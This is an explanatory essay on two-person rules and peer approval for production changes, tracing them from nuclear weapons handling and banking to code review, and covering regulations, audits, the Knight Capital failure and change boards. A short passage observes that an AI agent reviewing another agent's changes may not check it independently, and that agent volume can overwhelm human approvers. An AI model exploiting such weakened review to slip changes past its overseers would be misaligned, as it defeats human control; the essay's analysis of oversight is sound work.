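# Two-person rules and peer approval for high-consequence production changes

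## What is a two-person rule and what can it stop?

A two-person rule allows an action only if two authorised people take part in it or consent to it. Missile crews work under one, as do bank staff who open vaults or release large payments. Many software companies apply one to the systems their customers use. The aim is to prevent anyone from doing serious damage alone, whether that person is careless, dishonest or a thief impersonating someone authorised.

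Suppose an engineer at a software company has a ticket to delete an old customer database, because the customers have moved to a newer system and the old one costs money to run. Deleting it is a production change, meaning any change to the code, configuration, data or infrastructure of a system in live use. Without a two-person rule, she can delete the database with an administrator's password and one command. Under the rule, she writes the deletion as a small edit to the files that describe the company's infrastructure and submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the shared code. She is the author, and a colleague who examines the edit is a reviewer. If the change cannot proceed without his consent, he is also the approver. He reads the edit, perhaps asks whether the backups work, and approves it. A deployment program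 then confirms that the approval exists and deletes the database.

That last step matters because an engineer who still holds a password that lets her delete the database directly can skip her colleague's approval. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes the company's internal controls as of May 2024, shows one way to prevent this. Most of Google's source code needs approval from at least one engineer other than the author. An isolated build system turns the code into a program and signs a certificate recording which sources went into it. When someone asks Borg, the software that runs Google's services, to start the program, Borg first checks it against a policy for that service, even if that person is authorized to deploy it. Changes to the policy also need review. Developers can override the block in an emergency, but they must give a justification, and the system alerts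 both the central security team and the team that owns the service.

### Three forms of the rule

In joint action, two people perform the action together, as when two officers turn two keys at the same moment. The official US definition of *two-person control*, in the glossary of the standards institute NIST, is of this kind. It requires at least two authorised individuals to keep material under continuous surveillance and control, each "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures", so holding a key is not enough.

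*Two-Person Control Administration*, a 2009 paper by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, applied joint action to system administration. Their prototype, ISE-T (for "I See Everything Twice"), gives each of two administrators a separate copy of the machine. Both carry out the whole task on their copies, and the program compares the resulting files. It changes the real machine only if the two sets of changes are equivalent. To restart the machine, each administrator must create an empty file named "reboot" in a special directory.

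In sequential approval, one person prepares the work and another releases it later. Pull requests work this way, as does the practice bankers call maker-checker. Sequential approval takes less work than doing everything twice. A proposed approver mode for ISE-T also uses it, with a senior administrator approving or rejecting a junior's work.

With split knowledge, each person holds half of a secret. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a literature review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow where two guards each knew part of the vault's combination. Our engineer's company could encrypt the last backup of the old database and give each of two employees half of the key.

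The forms share a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called "separation of privilege" in a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computers. If a lock needs two keys and different people hold them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The keys must stay with different people, which is easy to get wrong on a computer. Microsoft's *Why administrative passwords will never be like nuclear missile launchers* points out that a login screen with two password fields doesn't enforce this separation, because one person who knows both passwords can type both.

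### Four dangers

The deletion can go wrong in at least four ways, and what the approver needs in order to stop it differs each time.

The engineer may make a slip, which means she intends the right action but performs the wrong one. For example, she means to delete the old database but types the name of the current one, which differs by a digit. The approver can catch this only if he sees the exact target before the command runs and knows which database she meant. A request headed "clean up old database" shows him only her intention. In its handbook on secure and reliable systems, Google recommends narrow approvals where possible, because an approver can be much surer of what he is authorising when he consents to one small, well-defined operation than when he lets a colleague into a group with broad powers.

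A mistaken plan is harder to catch. Suppose she deletes the database she meant to delete, but the billing program still reads from it on the last day of every month. The command matches the ticket, so the approver can stop the deletion only if he knows something about the system that she doesn't, or finds it out, for instance by looking up which programs have connected to the database over the past few weeks. Having two people do the work separately helps little, because comparing their results only shows whether they did the same thing. If two administrators using ISE-T receive the same misguided ticket, both will delete the database, the copies will match and the deletion will go through.

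A two-person rule can also protect against a malicious insider, such as an engineer who knows that customers need the data and wants to hurt the company. The approver needs little expertise to stop her, but must be a different person who is unwilling to join in. This is the main difference from protecting against error, which requires a second competent examination. The rule also deters sabotage before anyone reviews the change, because an employee who has to show it to a colleague risks her job. Google counts this deterrence among the rule's benefits.

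The asymmetry holds only for open malice. A clever insider will disguise the deletion as routine tidying or bury it in a long and useful change, and a willing but inattentive approver will not stop it. Google says that an attacker must either compromise a second person or construct a change carefully enough to pass peer review. With disguised sabotage, the approver faces the same problem as with the mistaken plan, except that the author is now trying to mislead him.

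A control against malice must also be harder to bypass than one against mistakes. An "are you sure?" prompt helps prevent slips even though anyone can click past it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a mechanism that users can deliberately bypass has little value against attack. *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a similar weakness in accounting software. Split responsibility means that most frauds need two or more staff to collude, but the control is often illusory because someone with full administrative access to the computer may be able to alter several records at once and keep the books in balance.

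A two-person rule for changes may also fail to stop an administrator from reading sensitive data. Potter and colleagues give the example of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent and Soviet spy who administered some of the bureau's counterintelligence computers and used them to find out whether he was under investigation. ISE-T, as they describe it, compares changes to files, so an administrator working alone in his copy of the machine could presumably still read what was there. The US National Security Agency tried to address this problem by introducing two-man control for system administrators, which Schneier (2013) discusses in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. USENIX's *Sysadmins in the Spotlight* quotes a press account of a rule for 1,000 administrators that would require a second check whenever one tried to access sensitive information. The same account described such in-house breaches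 as relatively rare, which suggests that approvers deal with mistakes far more often than with malice.

The fourth danger is a stolen account. The engineer is asleep, and somebody with her password submits the deletion under her name. On 11 March 2026 attackers disrupted Stryker, a US medical technology company. According to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, researchers at Cisco thought the attackers had probably entered the company's console for Microsoft Intune, a program for managing employees' devices from one place. The attackers then reportedly used its built-in wipe command to reset the devices. A week later CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to require a second administrative account to approve device wipes and other high-impact actions.

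One intruder with two logins can satisfy a two-person rule that only counts accounts. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* reports an unnamed source's claim that the attackers used one captured administrator account to create another with the highest privileges. If that is right, they could have approved their own actions under such a rule. CISA included changes to administrators' permissions among the actions that should need approval. This narrows the gap if the rule also covers creating powerful new accounts.

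In this case, the approver needs to know whether the request really comes from the engineer. He might find out by phoning, but not by reading the pull request more carefully. Google also notes that if all the approvers use the same centrally managed type of workstation, an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several. Its remedy for very risky operations is to make the requester confirm the request on a separate, hardened phone. Google adds that this does nothing by itself against insiders, who will confirm their own sabotage. It also remarks in its handbook, in a passage that *Reliability, security, and AI risk* reproduces, that an insider and an outsider with stolen credentials often differ little in practice. That seems fair about the damage they can do, but it is less true of the remedy, since a phone call that exposes the thief would not expose an insider.

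A two-person rule does little good if both people are coerced. In one case Pedersen recounts, from December 2004, criminals held the families of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast who had keys to the vault, and the two men let them take £26.5 million. At Brink's-Mat in 1983, an insider told the robbers which two guards to threaten. The rule also fails if the two people collude. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, a copy of a US government control on dual authorisation, suggests rotating the duty among staff, presumably because an insider who cannot choose her approver would find it harder to recruit an accomplice.

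### How much a second check removes

For errors there is some simple arithmetic. Imagine 100 changes with one error in each. The author rereads her work and misses 30% of the errors, so 30 faulty changes reach the approver. He also misses 30% of what he examines, and 30% of 30 is 9:

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

So 9% of the errors pass. If the approver never looks and approves everything, he misses all 30 and the figure is 30%, exactly as if there were no rule. The log will show two names beside every change in either case. (The 30% is an invented round number.)

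Most approvers presumably fall somewhere between. Write *a* for the share of errors that the author misses, *b* for the share that the approver misses when he does look, and *r* for the share of changes that he really examines. Provided that the changes he skips are no more faulty than the others, the share of errors that pass is

*a* × [1 − *r*(1 − *b*)]

If *a* and *b* are both 30% and the approver examines half of the changes, 19.5% of the errors pass, about twice as many as when the approver examines every change.

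The multiplication depends on independence, which means that whatever led the author into an error must not affect the approver's chance of missing it. Suppose both learned the system from the same out-of-date diagram, which leaves out the billing program. Many of the errors the author misses on rereading will be ones the diagram hides, and it hides them from the approver too. If she misses 30 errors out of 100, he might miss 20 of those 30, even though he misses only 30% of errors in general. Then 20% pass, however carefully he reads. An approver with a different source of knowledge, such as someone from the billing team, might catch more of them.

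Forms of the rule differ in how independently the two people work. Under ISE-T, both administrators work out the task for themselves, whereas the approver of a pull request starts with the author's answer and usually the author's explanation of why it is right. Potter and colleagues concede, however, that ISE-T is too expensive for many commercial sites, and one commenter on Schneier's post predicted that a team of two administrators would get less done than one good one.

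An AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing code or running commands, can now write the pull request that deletes the database, and another model can review it. The second model may not decide independently of the first, as protection against sabotage requires, and it may miss the same mistakes. If agents send a human approver more changes than he can read, *r* in the formula falls towards zero.

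The value of a two-person rule for production changes therefore depends on how often the approver is capable of finding the error and actually looks for it. It also depends on how much protection the check still provides when the author, the approver or both are AI.

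## How did the rule get from nuclear weapons to software?

US rules for handling nuclear weapons require a second person who can recognise an error and is watching when it happens. The approval of a pull request often involves no such person. Software companies' approvals seem to descend at least as much from bankers' precautions against theft and programmers' attempts to find bugs early as from the nuclear rules.

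### Older than the bomb

In his review for Sandia, Pedersen found the rule in use in 1855, although it is commonly traced to the Cold War. The South-Eastern Railway was carrying gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks that needed different keys. It kept keys in London and at the port of Folkestone, so that nobody could open the safes on the train. The locks worked as intended, but the railway looked after the keys badly. A thief got a wax impression of one key from an employee in London and made his own impression of the other, which a railway worker kept in an unlocked cupboard.

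Bankers turned the idea into a procedure. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed a vault of safe-deposit boxes, and that the safe-deposit company never keep a key to a rented box. The committee was mainly concerned with liability, since a company that could not open a box alone could better defend itself when a customer accused it of theft. By 1914 one Illinois company could tell a court that its boxes opened only with two keys or combinations, the customer's and its own. Pedersen infers that this two-key system was standard practice by then.

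Less is documented about when the armed forces adopted the rule for nuclear weapons. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018), an entry in an online primer on nuclear command, lists the rule's history and known violations as topics still to be added. The bankers clearly used the rule first, but that doesn't show that the military learned it from them.

### The Two-Person Concept

The U.S. Air Force calls its version the Two-Person Concept. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (AFI 91-104, 2013) aimed to stop anyone acting alone from carrying out "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. A broader instruction, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (AFI 91-101, 2020), superseded it. The new instruction has a more modest goal for the concept, to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts. This seems more realistic,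 since two people can miss the same error.

The conditions for joining a team hardly changed. Each of its two or more members must be certified under a programme that screens staff for reliability, know the task's safety and security requirements, have finished the relevant training and be assigned to the task. Each must also be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, and must step in immediately to stop it. The team keeps watch until authorised colleagues relieve it or the weapon is secure.

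In a "no-lone zone", at least two authorised people must be present during any task. If someone is alone there with an opportunity to tamper with a weapon, that is a reportable violation, even if she touches nothing. The Air Force lets a team member use a lavatory inside the zone, out of the others' sight, if at least two others remain, they know where she is and why, and the lavatory gives no access to the weapon.

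Teams may deviate from the concept when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. War exercises don't count as emergencies, and under the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020) the unit must report the event to its weapons safety office. During some maintenance work, once crews have removed all the critical components from a launch control centre, one qualified person may watch a particular door alone if it has two combination locks. The instruction's amended text makes explicit that no team member may know both combinations, so split knowledge replaces the second observer.

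The Energy Department, whose contractors assemble and dismantle the weapons, has a similar list. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), each member of a team must:

- hold certification in a human reliability programme;
- have authorised access to the area;
- have technical knowledge of the task;
- know the relevant safety and security requirements;
- be in a position to detect incorrect or unauthorised acts and take appropriate action.

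The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety Manual* (2009) contains the same five demands in almost the same words.

For the most vulnerable work, such as handling an exposed charge of conventional high explosive, the department adds "person-to-person coverage". Nobody may be alone within about six feet of the assembly. Both workers are responsible for the safety of every operation, and both must watch it to make sure it is authorised and correct. Someone reads each step aloud, the team performs it, and only then does someone record it as complete, which makes it hard to sign off a step without seeing it. If the two workers can't both move away from the explosive during the reading, a third person must read.

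### Launching a Minuteman

The best-known two-person procedure is the launch of a Minuteman missile from an underground control centre. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* and several accounts by the National Park Service, which describe the procedure as crews historically practised it, give these steps:

1. A launch order arrives by radio. Both officers check it against secret authentication codes and must agree that it is genuine.
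2. Each officer removes a padlock from a small red steel box that holds the two launch keys. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, the officers put their own padlocks on the box at the start of the shift, so neither can get at the keys alone.
3. They strap themselves into their chairs and insert the keys. The commander calls out codes to verify the message and the deputy repeats them. The deputy also sets a row of switches, one for each missile.
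4. They turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both.
5. A second "vote" to launch comes from another control centre or from an airborne command centre.

Air Force Global Strike Command describes the launch vote as turning a key and three other switches at the same time, which one person cannot do with two hands.

Physical distance shows only that two people took part. They exercise judgment in step 1, and the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) still require both officers to authenticate an order before acting on it. The rules also let crews at other control centres intervene. Normally, at least two centres must monitor each missile in a squadron and be able to inhibit its launch. If only one launch command arrives, a timer must give the other crews at least 30 minutes to notice and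 stop the launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must start inhibiting the launch immediately.

One of the two officers may sleep on duty, but both must be awake if, for example, the authentication codes are out of their locked container, the blast door is unsecured or an outsider is in the room (with an exception for certain commanders). Two crews broke this rule in 2013 by deliberately leaving the blast door open while one of the two officers in each centre slept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*.

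### Six warheads nobody recognised

The failure at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota was more serious. On 29 August 2007 airmen there loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The Air Force and a Defense Science Board task force led by the retired general Larry Welch both investigated, and the task force reported in February 2008.

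The investigations found a series of skipped checks. Planners had swapped one group of six missiles for another, but the crew in the storage bunker was working from an out-of-date schedule and did not properly verify what the missiles carried. A transport crew towed them away without checking them, and the munitions control centre approved them for loading without confirming that they were ready. Before take-off, the bomber's radar navigator inspected only the missiles under the right wing, all of which had dummy warheads, and signed for all twelve. Staff at Barksdale recognised the nuclear warheads about 36 hours after they had left the bunker. The Air Force withdrew reliability certification from some 65 people, though not all of them had personally skipped a check.

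Each group could suppose that an earlier one had checked. The political scientist Scott Sagan had described this danger in 2004, when he argued that redundant guards may come to rely on one another. The case also exposes a different weakness, which is that a two-person rule for nuclear weapons takes effect only when somebody recognises a nuclear weapon. The bomber stood overnight at Minot without the special guard that nuclear weapons require because everyone thought it carried dummies. Similarly, a production change can get fewer checks than it needs if someone wrongly labels it harmless.

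The way to prevent mistaken identity is to make the dangerous object hard to mistake, rather than to add a third signature. The Energy Department's 2026 order generally forbids staff to store or transport a nuclear explosive with anything they could mistake for one, and requires distinguishing marks on both real weapons and imitations. An engineer could apply the same principle by giving two databases names that differ by more than a digit.

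### Into computing

Missile crews also had to protect codes, which brought the rule close to computing. The 2023 missile rules forbid any individual, or any single courier or installation team, to hold a combination of codes that would reveal how to enable or launch a weapon. A two-person team must control any device that contains the codes in readable form until someone overwrites, replaces or destroys the data.

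Mathematics can partly enforce a two-person rule for computer keys. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing. For example, if the secret is 7 and two people must cooperate to learn it, a random slope, say 3, gives the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. One person receives the point (1, 10) and the other (2, 13). Together they can draw the line and see that it meets the vertical axis at 7. The first person alone has only one point, and lines of every slope pass through it, so the secret could be anything. The real scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, and a curve with more bends when more than two people must cooperate. Pedersen describes a large-scale use at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, where at least five people holding shares must cooperate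 to recover a key that protects the domain name system.

Secret sharing ensures that enough people have consented before a key is used, but it doesn't require them to understand what the key will do. It does the same job as the locks on the red box, while step 1 of the launch procedure still depends on people.

The clearest example of borrowing from the nuclear rules was the National Security Agency (NSA)'s two-person rule for system administrators. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced it in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as an administrator there, copied a large number of secret documents and gave many to journalists. Officials explicitly compared the rule with the handling of nuclear weapons. But in 2018 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centres and equipment rooms.

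Business computing had a different model. Clark and Wilson (1987) compared commercial and military computer security and argued that companies worried more about fraud and error than about leaks. The remedy came from bookkeeping. One employee authorises a purchase, another records the delivery and a third authorises payment, so a false entry by any of them won't match the others' entries.

Code review began as a search for mistakes. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM published a method for inspecting designs and code. It typically involved four people: a moderator, the designer, the programmer who wrote the code and a tester. They studied the material separately, then met while one of them talked the others through the logic piece by piece. They recorded errors without trying to fix them during the meeting, and the moderator later checked the corrections. Fagan preferred a moderator from an unrelated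 project, for objectivity. Talking through the logic closely resembles the Energy Department's reading aloud, though I know of no evidence that either borrowed from the other.

Meetings of four take a lot of staff time, and programmers on different continents can't easily hold them. In open-source projects, contributors instead sent proposed changes to a mailing list, and others commented when they had time. GitHub, a code-sharing website that opened in 2008, made the pull request the usual form of this exchange. In 2016 it began to let a project's owners block a change until a reviewer had approved it. These reviews were not originally meant to catch saboteurs. An early Google employee introduced code review there mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, according to a 2018 study by Sadowski and colleagues. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg later made the same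 approvals part of the company's defence against insiders.

### What software kept

In software, the second person is usually no longer present when the change is made. A nuclear team watches each step as it happens, whereas the colleague who approves the deletion of the old database reads a description of it and may not be watching when it runs. A program like Google's can make sure that what runs is what he approved, but it may not detect that someone has connected a new billing program to the database since then.

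In software, competence is more a custom than a requirement for approvers. The Energy Department bars people without technical knowledge of the task from its two-person teams. A code platform can confirm that the approver has permission to approve, and some companies require someone responsible for that part of the code, but neither check shows that the approver knows which systems still read from the database. Ordinary software teams also rarely screen people for reliability as nuclear programs do.

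The ability to intervene carried over best to software, since an approver can refuse a change, but usually only before it starts. Two technicians working on a warhead can stop halfway through, and a missile crew can inhibit a launch that another crew has begun. Someone who approves a deletion of data normally has no further part in it, and the deletion may take only seconds.

Companies also kept the emergency exception and the duty to report its use, as Google's override shows. They have been slower to adopt the Air Force's definition of a violation. By that definition, a company breaks its two-person rule as soon as it lets an engineer keep a password that would allow her to delete the database alone, even if she never uses it.

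## Which laws and standards require a second approver?

Few laws or standards explicitly require a second person to approve a production change. Most require an organisation to control its changes but let it decide how. Many companies choose to require a second approver, and auditors then hold them to that choice. EU rules for financial firms come closest to making a second approver a general legal requirement.

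### What the texts demand

In the United States, much of this stems from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The section, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, requires management to take responsibility for internal control over financial reporting and assess its effectiveness every year. It also requires an outside auditor to report on that assessment, though PolicyRisk notes exemptions for smaller and some newer companies.

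PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, binds organisations that handle card data, mostly through their contracts. SOC 2 is an audit report that business customers request from companies that process their data. Its criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. US federal agencies must choose controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, which many private companies also use. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) fills in the details of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law for banks, insurers and other financial firms.

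| Text | Who must comply | Which changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | US public companies | None named | A yearly assessment of internal control over financial reporting |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | Handlers of card data whose staff review code manually | Changes to custom software | Review by a knowledgeable person other than the author, then review and approval by management |
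| PCI DSS 6.5 | Handlers of card data | All changes to system components in production | Documented approval by authorised parties, testing, and a way to recover from failure |
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | Companies that undergo a SOC 2 audit | Infrastructure, data, software and procedures | Authorisation, testing and approval, with no number of people |
| NIST AC-5 | Users of the NIST catalogue | Duties the organisation chooses | Separation of those duties, with access rights to match |
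| NIST AC-3(2) | Those who select it | Privileged commands and other actions the organisation lists | Approval by two authorised people |
| NIST CM-5(4) | Those who select it | Changes to components and information the organisation lists | Two qualified people to approve and implement the change |
| NIST CP-9(7) | Those who select it | Deletion of backups the organisation lists | Two qualified people to carry it out |
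| EU 2024/1774, Article 17 | Most EU financial firms | All changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems or security parameters | Independence of those who approve from those who request and implement |

Article 17 sets no minimum size for a change. The European Commission explains that separating the functions prevents conflicts of interest and helps firms evaluate changes objectively. But the article doesn't define whether a "function" is a department or just the role somebody plays in one change. If it is a department, a bank needs approvers from outside the engineer's team, but if it is a role, a teammate can approve the deletion as long as he neither asked for it nor carries it out. Even under the stricter reading, both people may rely on the same out-of-date diagram.

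In an emergency, a firm may make the change first, but it must have procedures to document, reassess and approve it afterwards. Some smaller firms fall under a lighter rule, Article 38, which Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* reproduces. They must also control and approve changes, but the article does not repeat the requirement for independent functions.

PCI DSS has the most specific requirement, but companies can easily avoid it. Requirement 6.2.3.1, reproduced in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, applies only if people review the code. The reviewer must then know secure coding and must not be the author, and management must also approve the change. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, someone formally accountable for releases counts as management if they are neither author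 nor reviewer, which would make three people in all. WithPCI also reproduces a note that companies may review code by automated means alone, in which case 6.2.3.1 does not apply. Somebody must still approve the change under 6.5, but the wording there does not expressly exclude the author.

PCI DSS also states what a manual review should achieve. To meet requirement 6.2.3.1 with its own method, a company must ensure that nobody can bypass the review and that the review "is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities".

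NIST's three dual-authorisation controls, AC-3(2), CM-5(4) and CP-9(7), are closest to the nuclear rules. The guidance on CM-5(4) expects both people to have the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. CP-9(7) would apply to our engineer if she wanted to delete the last backup of the old database. However, each control contains a blank in which the organisation lists the actions it covers, and NIST includes none of the three in its baselines, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An agency can therefore meet even the high baseline without them. (PCI DSS and NIST both write of "individuals", and whether an AI model can be one is a separate question. The EU's AI Act has a two-person clause too, but it concerns biometric identification.)

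### From the accounts to a pull request

Section 404 doesn't specify any control over code, so auditors have to derive one. They follow *AS 2201* (2007), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. It doesn't mention code review either, but directs auditors to start from the financial statements and work down to whatever could make them materially wrong.

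Suppose our engineer's company is listed in New York. Revenue is a large figure, so the auditors check how the billing program calculates it from customers' records. They can rely on the figure only if nobody can quietly alter the program or its data, so they also examine the company's controls over changes. TIBCO's *Process Elements* lists program changes among the IT general controls, which support many programs at once. AS 2110, a companion standard, gives examples of risks to consider, including unauthorised changes to programs and IT staff whose excessive access breaks down the separation of duties.

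The company's policy addresses both risks by requiring an engineer other than the author to approve every production change. The auditors can then test for a second approver, even though the law doesn't mention one. Similarly, in a SOC 2 audit, the company describes its own controls, and if these include a second approver, the auditors check for one.

Other controls could replace a second approver. The PCAOB accepts that a small company may have too few staff to separate duties, and tells auditors to evaluate whatever the company does instead. For example, the owner might read a list of changes each week. Auditors also needn't test controls whose failure could not materially affect the accounts, so the audit may not cover changes to systems that have no bearing on the accounts.

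Fewer companies may face this outside test in future. The auditor's report is generally compulsory for companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $75 million, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed raising the threshold to $2 billion. The agency estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, including those that already are, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. Together they make up only about 6.5% of the market by value of publicly held shares. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that Congress meant lighter treatment as temporary help for young companies, whereas the proposal would make it the permanent default. Management at exempt companies would still have to assess its own controls.

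### One deletion in the sample

The auditors first need the population, which is the complete list of production changes in the period. A list of tickets isn't enough, because a change that skipped the process may have no ticket. The deployment program's log is better, but it may miss changes that an engineer made directly with an administrator's password. Amendments to the audit rules published in the Federal Register (2024) put more emphasis on IT controls, partly because so much audit evidence is now electronic.

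Next, the auditors draw a sample. AS 2201 doesn't set a sample size, so suppose they pick 25 changes at random, including the deletion of the old database. Its ticket gives the reason. The pull request shows that the engineer submitted the change and that a different account approved it before the deployment program ran it. The auditors check that the second account belongs to an employee with authority to approve, save a copy of the record and move on to the next change.

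If a share *d* of all changes has no approval, the chance that a random sample of *n* changes contains none of them is approximately

(1 − *d*)^*n*

If the auditors sample 25 changes and 10% of all changes lack approval, the chance that they find no unapproved change is about 7%. If 1% lack approval, the chance is about 78%. The auditors will therefore probably notice if approval is often skipped, but if only 80 of the 8,000 changes lack it, they will probably miss them all. Even if they find one, the control doesn't automatically fail. The PCAOB says that a control need not work without any deviation to be effective, and leaves the auditors to judge how much a lapse matters.

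However large the sample, the test cannot detect approvals given without looking, so it gives no information about *r*, the share of changes that the approver really examines. The audit record is the same whether the colleague approved the deletion in four seconds or spent an hour finding out which programs still read from the database.

AS 2201 in principle requires more than this. Auditors should determine whether the person who performs a control is competent to perform it effectively. The standard also ranks audit methods by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce, from asking people, which is the weakest, to watching them work, inspecting documents and finally performing the control again. Checking an approval record counts as inspecting documents. To perform a code review again, the auditors would have to read the change themselves, or hire someone who could, and see whether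 the approver had missed anything. This takes time and good knowledge of the company's systems, so they presumably seldom do it. The PCI DSS testing procedures for code review, which WithPCI reproduces, similarly have the assessor read the company's procedures, interview staff and examine evidence that reviews took place.

The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than controls that depend on an individual. If a code platform blocks unapproved changes, auditors can focus on whether the block works and who can turn it off. This gives them better evidence that every change was approved, but no more evidence of what the approvers did.

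This is a less serious failing in a financial audit than it sounds. Auditors want to know whether the financial statements could be materially wrong, and requiring approval from a second user account does make it harder for one dishonest employee to falsify them. But the company would be wrong to treat a clean audit as evidence that its approvers catch errors.

### The missing technician at Knight Capital

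After an accident, a regulator may decide that a company should have had a second check even though no rule explicitly required one. The SEC did so with Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, according to the order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In July 2012 Knight was updating the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, so that its customers could use a new trading scheme. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and meant to delete it as part of the update. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring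 a review.

Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and should have stopped once they added up to the full amount. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered this stop, and it had not tested the function again. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server, which kept buying and selling. Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million.

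Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Then, while trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse because the flag now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC charged Knight under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of trading directly on the exchanges. It found several violations, including inadequate controls for deploying new code. The SEC wrote that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the disaster. It made similar remarks about monitoring the emails and retesting Power Peg in 2005. Knight agreed to pay $12 million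 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

A second technician's check was one of several precautions that could have made Knight's controls adequate, so the order does not establish that every broker needs one. Approval of a pull request would not have been enough, because the new code worked correctly wherever Knight installed it. The second technician would have had to compare all eight servers after the installation, which a program could also have done. A second person might well have agreed to remove the new code from the seven good servers if he also believed it was at fault.

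The SEC also criticised Knight for confusing the existence of controls with their quality. Knight's staff disagreed about whether some of the firm's internal procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that controls existed. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but the SEC held that this did not certify that the controls were reasonably designed and did comply. Similarly, an approval record can show that a second person approved a change without showing that they reviewed it well.

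### Does outside approval prevent failures?

Many organisations meet these demands with a change advisory board, a committee outside the engineer's team that approves changes before release. The best-known criticism of such boards comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a Google research programme unrelated to the EU act with the same initials.

DORA surveys people who work in software about how their organisation approves changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how often they release, what share of changes fails and how quickly they restore service afterwards. The researchers look for statistical relationships between the answers. According to sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, found that external approval was associated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery, and had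 no correlation with the share of changes that failed. Sysdesign-wiki also quotes a passage that describes external approval as "worse than having no change approval process at all".

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports similar findings from the 2019 survey. Approval by a board or senior manager was associated with slower delivery, and the researchers found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failures. They suggest that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches, and say their data support this.

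A survey of this kind shows only association. Organisations with old and fragile systems may both fail more often and set up more boards. Failures may also lead organisations to create boards. DORA warns that organisations often respond to instability by adding heavier approvals, and if they do, boards would tend to appear where failures are common even if they prevented some. The finding that boards don't reduce failures is therefore weaker than the finding that they cause delay, which is believable even without a survey. The claim that boards are worse than no approval at all goes well beyond the correlations.

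Records of actual changes also provide little evidence that boards are effective. *Implementing technology change*, a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed over a million production changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. Firms send boards their most complex changes, which could explain the higher rate, and engineers may prepare better when they know a board will review their work. But there is little evidence that a board works as a check if it never rejects anything. The FCA suggested that many boards act more like flight controllers, presumably meaning that they coordinate changes rather than judge them.

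The same review found that firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents, so formal control isn't necessarily the problem. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, which draws on a separate survey, found that effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, but sending every change to a board did not correlate with the failure rate. Boards may do better if they review only the few changes that deserve their attention.

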